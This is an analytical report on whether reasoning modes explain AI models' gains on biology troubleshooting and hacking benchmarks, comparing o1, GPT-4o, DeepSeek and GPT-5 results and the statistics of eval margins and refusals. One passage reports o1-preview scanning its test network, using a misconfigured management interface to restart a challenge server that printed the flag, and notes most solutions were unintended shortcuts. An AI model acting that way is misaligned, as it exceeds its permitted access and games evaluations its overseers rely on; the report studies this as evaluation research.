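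The comparison between R1 and R1-0528 is the most useful one here. Both models always reason, yet the update more than doubled the Cybench score, a gain of almost 19 points. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so the models didn't change between runs. Better reasoning may explain part of the gain. Better tool use is another likely cause, since DeepSeek had said it expected to fix R1's weak tool use in its next version. The smaller gain on GPQA, where the model needs no tools, fits this explanation, although R1 also had less room to improve there.

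The meaning of V3.1's scores depends on whether CAISI ran it with thinking on or off. If thinking was off, DeepSeek had made a model that could match or beat R1-0528 at hacking without a separate reasoning passage. If thinking was on, the table compares three reasoning models and doesn't show the effect of turning thinking on or off. V3.1's lead is largest on SWE-bench Verified and disappears on GPQA, which would make sense in either mode if DeepSeek had trained it more heavily for agentic work.

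Taking V3's scores from one tester and R1's from another wouldn't fill the gap for agent tests, because testers can get very different results for the same model. DeepSeek reported 49.2% for R1 on SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI measured 25.4%. CAISI has said that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token limits. On GPQA, the two results for R1 were only about a point apart (71.5% and 72.6%). Combining results from different testers is less risky for question-and-answer tests, but on hacking challenges, differences in test conditions could easily affect scores more than reasoning does.

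CAISI's more recent evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't compare thinking modes either. In April 2026, CAISI ran the model at maximum thinking, as DeepSeek recommends, and tested the American models at their "max" or "xhigh" settings. The hacking test had 285 difficult challenges from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. V4 Pro scored 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

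CAISI partly estimated V4 Pro's 32% from a sample of the challenges. Its statistical model gives each AI model a single ability θ for everything from mathematics to hacking, gives each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). If thinking helped V4 Pro with mathematics but not with hacking, the mathematics gain could still raise its estimated hacking score. A fair comparison of V4 Pro's thinking modes would require running the same challenges in both.

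## How far did o1 outscore GPT-4o on laboratory troubleshooting and hacking?

In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 outscored GPT-4o by 8 to 18 percentage points on three tests of laboratory troubleshooting. In government tests on 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 18 and GPT-4o solved 11. But these results compare two different models rather than one model with thinking on and off, and OpenAI's account of its hacking results shows how much a score can depend on things other than reasoning.

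OpenAI (2024) released the first *OpenAI o1 System Card* in September for o1-preview, an early version of o1. A second card with the same title (OpenAI, 2024) followed in December, with results for o1 itself.

### The lead on laboratory questions

| Test | GPT-4o (derived) | o1 | o1's lead in points | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | about 41% | 59% | 18 | 40% average |
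| ProtocolQA, 108 short-answer questions | about 16% | about 24% (derived) | 8 | 42% median, 57% consensus |
| BioLP-Bench | about 20% | 33–34% | 13–14 | 38.4% average |

The GPT-4o scores come from subtracting the leads that OpenAI stated from o1's scores. In virology, 59% minus 18 points gives 41%. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, implies the same score, since it reports 56% for GPT-4.5, 15 points above GPT-4o. For ProtocolQA, the same card reports 18% for GPT-4.5, 6 points below o1. That implies 24% for o1 and 16% for GPT-4o, provided OpenAI didn't change the grading between reports.

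OpenAI tested o1 both with and without its safety training. On ProtocolQA, o1 led GPT-4o by 8 points with the training and by 6 without it. On BioLP-Bench, o1-preview scored 36%, slightly higher than either version of o1 and about 16 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI also wrote 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had encountered in their careers. All the o1 models beat GPT-4o on these by at least 11 points.

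The ProtocolQA lead was much larger when the questions were multiple-choice. In September, GPT-4o scored 57.4% on that version and the finished o1-preview scored 81%, a gap of almost 24 points. The scoring method may partly explain why the lead was larger. For multiple-choice questions, OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers from each model, but it graded short answers one at a time. Taking the most common answer helps a model that gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so it can widen the gap between a model that usually finds the right option and one that often doesn't.

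In September, o1-preview showed little or no gain over GPT-4o on two other multiple-choice tests. On 33 questions from CloningScenarios, GPT-4o scored 39.4%, and o1-preview scored 39.4% without safety training and 36.4% with it. On OpenAI's unpublished questions about tacit knowledge, GPT-4o scored 66.7%, and o1-preview scored 69.1% without safety training and 66.7% with it. OpenAI described the 2.4-point lead as non-trivial.

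A few months later, Anthropic found that longer thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on ProtocolQA but not on CloningScenarios, a similar pattern within a single model. This makes it more plausible that reasoning caused at least part of o1-preview's lead on ProtocolQA, though it doesn't show how much.

o1 also outscored GPT-4o when biologists with PhDs compared each model's longer answers to questions about biological threats with answers from human experts. For accuracy, the biologists preferred GPT-4o's answer to the expert's 51.5% of the time and o1's 75% of the time. For ease of carrying out the procedure in a laboratory, the figures were 54.1% and 80%. The comparison used versions of both models without safety training because the released models refused some of the questions.

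### Objections to OpenAI's reading of the biology tests

OpenAI rated o1-preview as a "medium" biological risk. It concluded that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but couldn't enable non-experts to create one, because they would still lack hands-on laboratory skills. In September, its published evidence on those skills consisted of the three multiple-choice tests: ProtocolQA, CloningScenarios and the tacit-knowledge questions.

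Critics soon questioned whether the tests supported that conclusion. They argued that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, about the same as the 79% that FutureHouse's human experts had scored using web searches. OpenAI's September card didn't mention the human score. It also gave no expert score for the tacit-knowledge questions, so readers couldn't tell whether 66.7% was a pass or a failure.

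On CloningScenarios, OpenAI's models scored clearly below human experts, who got about 60%. But the experts could use specialised DNA software and the models couldn't, so the critics thought a better set-up might have narrowed the gap.

The December card filled some of these gaps. OpenAI added the short-answer tests and an expert baseline for ProtocolQA, on which every model scored well below the median expert. On the tacit-knowledge questions, the median expert scored 57% and the experts' consensus scored 80%. Every model beat the median expert, including GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, so o1's extra points made little difference to the comparison with people.

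OpenAI ran the biology and hacking tests on a near-final version of o1, according to an updated web edition of the December card (OpenAI, 2024). Later training improved how well the model followed instructions and required formats, but the base model stayed the same, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. Mowshowitz disagreed in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, arguing that results from a weaker version couldn't establish what the released model could do. If he is right, the published results probably understate the released model's lead over GPT-4o.

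Such late changes can be large. The multiple-choice ProtocolQA score rose from 73.1% for a near-final version of o1-preview to 81% for the finished one. Both versions reasoned before answering, yet the rise is as large as o1's lead over GPT-4o on the short-answer questions.

### OpenAI's hacking results

OpenAI gave each model 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. It gave no score for GPT-4o in its written results, and the chart in the September card shows a bar for GPT-4o without a number.

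| Level | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1-preview, December 2024 | o1, December 2024 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 43.0% | 50% | 46.0% | 53% |
| Collegiate | 0% | 25% | 13.0% | 16% |
| Professional | 7.3% | 16% | 13.0% | 2% |

GPT-4o's September score can't be fairly compared with o1's December scores, because OpenAI changed its method in between. o1-preview's collegiate score rose from 0% to 25%, although OpenAI described the differences caused by the change as slight. The September figures in the table are for the finished o1-preview, and OpenAI appears to have used that version again in December. If so, the new method alone added 25 points at the collegiate level, more than o1's lead over GPT-4o on any of the three troubleshooting tests.

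The December results also make it harder to credit reasoning with o1's performance. o1 did worse than the earlier o1-preview at every level, which OpenAI attributed largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. As with DeepSeek-R1, an agent with a sound plan can fail because it formats a command wrongly. Both models had reasoning training, so its presence can't explain the 12-point gap between them at the collegiate level.

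The same thing could happen between GPT-4o and o1. If GPT-4o followed the harness's instructions better than the tested version of o1, its score would include successes that o1 missed only because of formatting, and the gap would understate what reasoning added. If GPT-4o followed them less well, the gap would overstate it. OpenAI published nothing that would let readers correct for this.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had similar trouble with an earlier version of o1 on general agent tasks. It estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. In a simple harness, o1 seemed to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no reasoning mode. After METR adapted the harness, partly by adding a choice among six options at each step, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in the simple harness.

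OpenAI did credit reasoning with making o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini better than GPT-4o at breaking a hacking task into parts, choosing a strategy and revising a plan that had failed. It also thought reasoning made models more likely to engage in "reward hacking", which means reaching a goal by an easier route than the designers intended.

When the server for one challenge failed to start, a version of o1-preview without safety training scanned the network and found a misconfigured interface for managing the test machines. It used the interface to start a new copy of the broken server with a command that printed the flag. The episode shows persistence and planning, but OpenAI didn't measure how many extra challenges such behaviour solved. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found in September were shortcuts that the contest organisers hadn't foreseen, so the scores partly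 measure skill at finding such shortcuts.

### A government test of both models

The best hacking comparison between GPT-4o and o1 came from outside OpenAI. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, published a joint test of o1 before its release. The American institute gave five models ten attempts each at the 40 Cybench challenges, with the same limit of 100 messages per attempt. Four of the results bear on the question here:

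| Model | Reasoning training | Solved at least once | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 18 of 40 | 34.5% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 14 of 40 | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | No | 14 of 40 | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 11 of 40 | 21.0% |

o1 outscored GPT-4o partly because it was more reliable. It succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 11 challenges that GPT-4o ever solved, while GPT-4o averaged about 76% on them. This difference accounts for nearly half of the gap in average success per attempt, and the other seven challenges, which GPT-4o never solved, account for the rest. Three of those seven were cryptography challenges that no other model in the test solved, and o1 solved one of them only once in ten attempts.

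The institute also found that o1 kept solving new challenges late in its message allowance, after the other models had mostly stopped making progress. This could be because reasoning helps an agent recover from dead ends, or because o1 was better trained for long tasks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which had no reasoning training, solved as many challenges as o1-preview and succeeded more often per attempt. This makes the simple explanation harder to accept, because differences between developers' models can cancel out whatever o1-preview gained from reasoning. Claude also did better than o1 on the British institute's own set of 47 challenges. Of those the institute rated as suitable for a technical person without security expertise, Claude solved 90% and o1 solved 79%.

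The version of o1 tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Both institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. The seven-challenge lead over GPT-4o may therefore underestimate o1's ability, as OpenAI's own scores may for much the same reason.

### What OpenAI has left undisclosed

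OpenAI says it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning but doesn't say which pretrained model it started from. The training material included scientific literature, "reasoning data", paywalled content and specialised archives. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this material it also used to train GPT-4o. If o1 was trained on more laboratory protocols, it could have done better on troubleshooting questions without reasoning any better.

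o1 may have been able to recall more facts than GPT-4o. It scored 47% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while GPT-4o scored 38%. o1 may have learned more, or reasoning may have helped it retrieve or check what it knew. As a precaution, OpenAI also removed some sensitive material on biological and chemical weapons from o1's training data, which would have put o1 at a disadvantage on a few of the tests if GPT-4o's data had less filtering.

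GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how well a model could do without o1's reasoning. According to the web edition of the *GPT-4.5 system card*, it builds on GPT-4o by scaling up pretraining, and OpenAI contrasts the model with its reasoning models. In virology, GPT-4.5 gained 15 of the 18 points that separated GPT-4o from o1. On BioLP-Bench it scored 29%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap, but on ProtocolQA it gained only about 2 of the 8 points. It beat o1 on high-school and collegiate hacking challenges but solved only 2% of the professional ones, compared with o1's 13%.

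These results show that a model without reasoning training can achieve an 18-point lead in virology, so the size of o1's lead is weak evidence that reasoning training caused it. They don't prove that greater knowledge was the cause, since two different changes can raise a score by the same amount. The evidence for reasoning is stronger on ProtocolQA and the professional hacking challenges, where a larger model gained little. Even there, o1 may differ from GPT-4o in ways other than reasoning training.

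### OpenAI's comparisons since o1

OpenAI could have repeated the comparison in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 as a system with a fast model and a thinking model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the thinking model as the successor to o3. But in the biology and hacking sections, OpenAI compared the thinking model with o3 and other reasoning models. SecureBio did the same in its outside tests, where GPT-5's thinking model scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test and o3 scored 42.0%.

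OpenAI published scores for both GPT-5 models on other subjects. On SimpleQA, for example, the fast model scored 46% and the thinking model 55%. By then OpenAI had also adopted the harder, multiple-answer version of the virology test, so o1's 59% can't be a baseline for later models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) contains the closest newer equivalent of the GPT-4o and o1 comparison. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's fast "Instant" models that the company treated as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI tested it alongside GPT-5.5 Thinking on 13 cyber range scenarios. The Instant model passed 10 (76.9%) and the Thinking model passed 12 (92.3%). GPT-5.4 Thinking, from the previous generation, passed nine.

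The name "Instant" is misleading because the public version still reasons at a low effort setting. For the hacking tests, OpenAI raised the effort to "xhigh" to find the most the model could do. The two-scenario gap is therefore between two different models that were both reasoning, and OpenAI attributes it to the Instant model's weakness on long tasks. The model's performance at its normal setting is unknown.

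GPT-5.5 Instant scored below the other models on TroubleshootingBench, a biology test, and below the expert threshold of 36.4%. OpenAI doesn't state the effort setting it used for that test, so the lower score could reflect less reasoning, a less capable model, or both.

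## Why does reasoning help on some of these tests and not on others?

Longer thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on only one of four LAB-Bench tests, ProtocolQA. Reasoning nearly tripled GPT-5's success rate on flaws in real software, but it barely changed most models' results on simpler hacking challenges. The best-supported explanation is that reasoning helps a model use facts it has but can't supply missing ones. Tools may matter too, because an agent with a command line can run a program instead of working out what it would do. A long reasoning passage can also use up the token allowance before the model answers. The developers' comparisons can't separate these explanations, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, general knowledge and programming.

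### Two laboratory questions

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. Heat separates the two strands, cooling lets short pieces of DNA called primers bind to them, and an enzyme extends the primers into new strands. Suppose a question describes a PCR that produced no copies. The primers bind only below about 60 °C, but someone has altered the protocol so that the binding step runs at 72 °C. A control reaction worked with the same enzyme and machine, but with primers that bind at 72 °C.

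Reasoning helps a model work out why a PCR failed because writing out the steps lets it use each conclusion in the next one. The control rules out a faulty enzyme or machine. Comparing the annealing temperature with the primers' melting temperature then shows that the primers never bound, so the fix is to lower the annealing temperature. Everything the model needs is in the question or in a textbook.

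Suppose a question asks which preservative a small supplier puts in its dilution buffer. If the model never saw the product sheet in training, reasoning can't produce the name, but clues can help the model eliminate options. If the buffer is for use with the enzyme horseradish peroxidase, the model may rule out sodium azide, knowing that it inhibits the enzyme. With four answer options, that raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

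The model may also have been trained on the product sheet but be unable to retrieve the information when it answers without reasoning. Reasoning helps a lot in such cases, so the difference between the two kinds of question is less clear than it first seems.

### Reasoning can help a model recall facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the preceding passage. They then asked about the same facts without the passages, with thinking on and off. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but with thinking off they couldn't recall roughly a quarter to a third of them.

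In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and no more than about 20% of the facts it hadn't stored. This supports the explanation based on missing facts, but it also means that reasoning can help with recall questions. Wikipedia is a favourable case, since models are much more likely to have seen its articles than a supplier's product sheet.

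Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match its length. Accuracy on a set of short factual questions was still higher than with thinking off, at 26.2% against 20.6%. Real reasoning worked better, apparently because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer. When they gave the model a short list of those facts and turned thinking off, it kept most of the gain in pass@k. Thinking didn't help more on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones, but few questions had those labels.

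The benefit of thinking for recall seems to level off quickly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied the length of thinking in 14 models. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy barely changed. This could explain Anthropic's flat results on three LAB-Bench tests, if the model had already recalled what it could at the shortest thinking setting.

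Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit. If nothing in a question points to the answer, extra computation by a fixed model can't add information about the answer. But it can make the model guess more often. At higher effort, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

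### Medical questions that need recall or inference

The clearest support for a split between recall and inference comes from French medical exams. Bazoge (2025), in *MediQAl*, used GPT-4o to label each question as mainly testing knowledge or mainly testing reasoning, and found clear errors in 8.4% of a sample. He then compared three reasoning models with related models that had no reasoning training. These are the results for multiple-choice questions with one correct answer:

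| Models compared | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 66.2% to 69.1% (+2.8) | 58.7% to 63.8% (+5.1) |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 65.0% to 74.8% (+9.8) | 54.6% to 70.6% (+16.0) |
| Llama 3.3 70B and a version trained on R1's outputs | 46.6% to 46.0% (−0.5) | 38.3% to 49.2% (+10.9) |

Thinking raised scores by an average of 4.0 points on knowledge questions and 10.7 on reasoning questions. On open-ended questions the gains were closer, at 16.6 and 18.8 points. This may be because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it in a list, so thinking can help more on knowledge questions too.

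The two models in each pair have different weights, so the gains include the effects of different training. Every model was also prompted to think step by step on the questions in the table, so the comparison isn't between reasoning and direct answers.

One test that kept the model's weights the same had the opposite result. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical tests into knowledge and reasoning questions. When they told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason step by step, its score rose by 8.5 points on knowledge questions (48.4% to 56.9%) and by 4.7 points on reasoning questions (36.0% to 40.7%). This is a small model with no reasoning training, so it may have been poor at the longer chains of inference. But the result is a reason not to predict the benefit of reasoning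 from a question's label, which doesn't show whether the model has stored the necessary facts.

Two other studies switched thinking on and off in Qwen models. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that thinking improved accuracy only slightly on two sets of medical questions. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), the models had to give the standard code for a German tumour diagnosis. This task resembles the reagent question, because a model can't easily work out a code it doesn't know. Thinking didn't improve accuracy and often lowered it. It also took more than 100 times as long, so the researchers ran it on only a tenth of their test data.

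### Supplying the missing facts

If a model fails because it lacks facts, giving it those facts should help more than teaching it to reason. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, tested this on GPQA and part of LAB-Bench. They fine-tuned copies of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning about mathematics and science. Separately, they extracted general facts from R1's reasoning on each test question, checked a sample to make sure the facts didn't give away the answer, and added the facts to the prompt.

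| Version | LAB-Bench part, Qwen | LAB-Bench part, Llama | GPQA, Qwen | GPQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.4% | 33.6% | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning | 33.8% | 36.6% | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Original model, facts supplied | 41.4% | 42.3% | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Fine-tuned, facts supplied | 43.9% | 48.7% | 54.5% | 54.7% |

On the LAB-Bench questions, giving the original models the facts raised their scores by about 9 points, while fine-tuning alone added only 1.5 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama. When the models had the facts, fine-tuning added 2.5 points for Qwen and about 6 for Llama. The increase for Qwen is too small to mean much, because reordering the facts moved scores by about as much. Llama's result is better evidence that reasoning helps more when the facts are available.

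However, R1 had mentioned the supplied facts while working on the same question, so they not only filled gaps in the small model's knowledge but also showed it what was relevant. Choosing the relevant facts is part of reasoning, but in this experiment it is counted as knowledge. Li and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned only on mathematics brought up more useful scientific facts than the original models, which knew those facts about equally well.

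In another test, supplying helpful information slightly reduced the benefit of thinking. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) reports that thinking added 9.9 points for a Qwen model with no extra information and 7–8 points with helpful information. The helpful information may have given the model some of what it would otherwise have had to work out by reasoning. With misleading information, thinking added only 2–3 points.

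Today's models still struggle on a test based on real laboratory work, even when they reason as much as they can. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the software company Benchling, contains 149 tasks drawn from changes scientists made to published protocols. Each model received the protocol and a scientist's question, and could search the web. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%.

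The models did comparatively well when they had to draw conclusions from experimental evidence. They did worse when they needed tacit knowledge, such as which of several approaches an expert would prefer. This fits the idea that reasoning can't replace missing knowledge, and web search may not help much with things that scientists seldom write down. But all nine models ran at their highest reasoning setting, so the test doesn't show how much reasoning helped with either kind of task. The researchers' explanation of the failures is also an informal interpretation rather than a measurement.

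Neither Claude 3.7 Sonnet nor o1-preview showed a gain on CloningScenarios, which is harder to explain this way. The test involves following a plan step by step, so reasoning should help about as much as it does on ProtocolQA. Knowing the facts may not be enough if the work consists of tracking long DNA sequences letter by letter.

### Running code instead of predicting its result

A model without tools has to work out what a program will do without running it. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, measured how much reasoning helps with this. They tested seven open-weight models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on six sets of programming tasks, with reasoning on and off. The models had no tools and made one attempt at each task.

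Two of the sets come from CRUXEval, which gives the model a short Python function. In one, the model must predict the function's output from its input, and in the other it must find an input that produces a given output. Reasoning raised the three Qwen3 models' scores on these tasks by an average of 34 percentage points.

An agent with a command line could get most of that benefit without a reasoning passage, by running the function and reading the output or by trying several inputs until one worked. The same applies to the few capture-the-flag challenges that need little more than running the supplied program.

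The results for writing code differed from those for predicting what code does. On EvalPlus, a set of short functions, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, the models often did about as well with reasoning off. But on two sets of competitive programming problems, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's scores by 25 and 30 points. These problems require the model to devise a method, which it can't get from running code, although running code can show that a method is wrong.

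Reasoning can still matter a great deal when an agent has tools. On CyberGym, GPT-5 could search the code and run commands in both modes, yet it did far better at high effort. It had to decide where to look in a large project before running commands could help.

*SWE-Test* comes closer to a direct test because it varied both feedback and reasoning effort. High effort added about as many successes with feedback as without, but the numbers are too small to be conclusive. A better test would run one model on the same challenges with thinking on and off, each with and without code execution.

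### Running out of tokens before the answer

Twist and colleagues allowed each model about 32,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. They recorded an overflow when a model reached the limit while still reasoning and so gave no answer. Overflow was rare on EvalPlus for most models, but OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B overflowed on an average of 21.4% of tasks across the six sets. The rate was over half for several combinations of model and test.

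In 94% of the overflows, the model was repeating the same text in a loop rather than making slow progress towards an answer. The larger Qwen models overflowed much less often, and Qwen3-32B almost never did on EvalPlus, BigCodeBench or CRUXEval. Overflow is therefore a less likely explanation for results from the much larger commercial models, unless the tester sets a tight limit.

Preventing overflow doesn't always improve accuracy. Prompting Qwen3-8B to briefly consider the main design issues cut its average overflow rate from 21.4% to 3.6%, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Many of the runs that overflowed would probably have failed anyway. However, forcing CodeReason-7B to stop reasoning at a moderate limit and answer raised its average score by almost 20 points. It had often been capable of a correct answer that it never reached.

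The length of a failed run is a poor guide to why it failed. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found that the gpt-oss models reasoned longest on questions they got wrong, but raising their reasoning effort from medium to high improved their overall results. Harder questions seem to cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answers.

Tight token limits affect some biology and hacking comparisons. Several open models in Bazoge's medical test were still reasoning when they hit the 8,192-token limit, which lowered their scores. The tight limit on Qwen3-235B-A22B may also have reduced its gain from thinking on CyberGym.

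Nearly all the failed runs in the capture-the-flag study by Honarvar and colleagues also ended at the token limit. But those agents could use tokens for commands as well as reasoning, so this doesn't show that reasoning left too few tokens for the answer. To find out, the researchers would need to count reasoning tokens separately, or repeat the failed runs with a higher token limit and see whether the high-reasoning agents improved more than the others.

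## Could chance, refusals or test settings explain the differences?

Chance alone could produce several of the smaller gaps, including o1's 8-point lead over GPT-4o on short-answer ProtocolQA questions. It is unlikely to explain the largest ones, such as GPT-5's gain on CyberGym. Refusal rates seem to differ little between thinking modes on ordinary prompts, but they can differ a lot when a tester tries to talk the model out of refusing. Test settings are harder to rule out, because developers seldom publish enough detail to check them.

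### How large a gap could chance produce?

A test contains only a sample of the questions that testers could have asked, and a model may answer the same question differently each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to allow for both. If two models score p1 and p2 on n questions, and their answers are treated as independent, the 95% margin on the gap is:

1.96 × √[p1(1 − p1)/n + p2(1 − p2)/n]

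If the gap is larger than the margin, chance is an unlikely explanation. Applying the formula to published results gives these margins:

| Comparison | Questions or tasks | Gap (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and GPT-4o, virology | 350 | 18 | 7 |
| o1 and GPT-4o, short-answer ProtocolQA | 108 | 8 | 11 |
| o1 and GPT-4o, Cybench | 40 | 17.5 | 21 |
| GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, CyberGym | 300 | 14 | 6 |
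| GLM-5.1 at high and low effort, *SWE-Test* with feedback | 60 | 13 | 17 |
| alias3-max with thinking on and off, *CT0* | 171 | 0.6 | 11 |

The ProtocolQA margin would be about 13 points if both scores were near 50%, where chance has the most effect.

A gap smaller than the margin doesn't show that thinking made no difference. The alias3-max result is compatible with anything from a 10-point loss to an 11-point gain. To conclude that thinking doesn't matter, a tester should decide beforehand the largest effect that would count as negligible, then show that the true effect is probably smaller than that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that includes such limits.

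Even these margins may be too narrow, because models tend to get related questions right or wrong together. The 171 *CT0* subtasks come from 40 challenges, and TroubleshootingBench has three questions for each protocol. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping made the standard error (the usual measure of random variation in a score) about three times larger on one reading test. *Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding that typical testing software reports standard errors 40–60% too small.

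Longer thinking helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only one of four LAB-Bench tests, ProtocolQA, and that could be luck. If thinking had no effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in four tests would be about 19%. But o1-preview's scores show a similar pattern, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a ranking. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU. After it corrected for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were no longer statistically significant.

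### Comparing answers question by question

Many of the questions that are hard for a model with thinking on are usually also hard with thinking off. A paired test accounts for this by using only the questions that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. Let b be the number that only the thinking-enabled run gets right, and c the number that only the thinking-disabled run gets right. The thinking-enabled score minus the thinking-disabled score is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of questions. If thinking makes no difference, each question on which the runs differ is equally likely to favor either one.

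Suppose, using invented results, that a model answers 26 of 108 questions correctly with thinking on and 17 with it off, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. It answers 16 questions correctly only with thinking on and 7 only with it off. If each of those 23 questions were equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time (exact two-sided p ≈ 0.09). By the usual 5% standard, chance remains a possible explanation.

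The same two totals can give very different answers:

| Right in both modes | Only with thinking on (b) | Only with thinking off (c) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 16 | 7 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 26 | 17 | 0.22 |

System cards usually publish only totals, so readers can't tell which row applies. Developers could publish b and c without revealing the dangerous questions, which they have good reason to keep secret. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a study of models that grade other models' answers, reports both figures. Only the thinking mode was right on 16.6% of the study's reasoning questions, and only the non-thinking mode was right on 1.7%.

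In November 2024, Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommended publishing question-level differences. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published three months later, did not include question-level differences between the model's results with thinking on and off.

The two governments' joint test of o1 is unusual in giving enough detail for a paired test. On Cybench, o1 solved all 11 challenges that GPT-4o solved, plus seven more. The paired test gives a p-value of about 0.016, so chance is unlikely to explain o1's lead, even though the 17.5-point gap is smaller than the margin calculated from the totals.

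For GPT-5 on CyberGym, the number of tasks solved at both settings hardly matters. Even if it were zero, 66 successes against 23 would give a p-value far below 0.001.

Asking each question several times also makes smaller differences detectable. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest gap that a paired test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points when each model answers every question ten times instead of once. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging repeated answers cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to 1–2.

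Collecting several answers per question can't fully make up for having few questions. Under Miller's assumptions, a 33-question test would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 33 points with one answer per question, or 19 points with ten. OpenAI's run of CloningScenarios and Anthropic's biological weapons set each had 33 questions, so either could easily have missed a moderate benefit from thinking.

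### When a model declines to answer

A model that refuses a question normally gets no credit, whether or not it knows the answer. Suppose a model is right on half of the questions it answers in both modes, but refuses 5% of the test in one mode and 20% in the other. Its scores will be 47.5% and 40%. Refusals alone would cause this 7.5-point gap, which is nearly as large as o1's lead on ProtocolQA.

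Refusals can be far more common than this. In its 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio found that two older models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused 35–90% of the questions in some biology sets. On a test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. GPT-5.5 refused almost none and scored 64.7%, but both older models scored higher on the questions they answered.

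SecureBio therefore also calculates a refusal-corrected score, which is correct answers divided by questions answered. This removes the penalty for refusing, but it can bias the score if a model refuses the most technical questions, because the remaining ones may be easier than the full test. Comparing two modes only on questions that both answered avoids part of this problem, but leaves little data when one mode refuses nine questions in ten.

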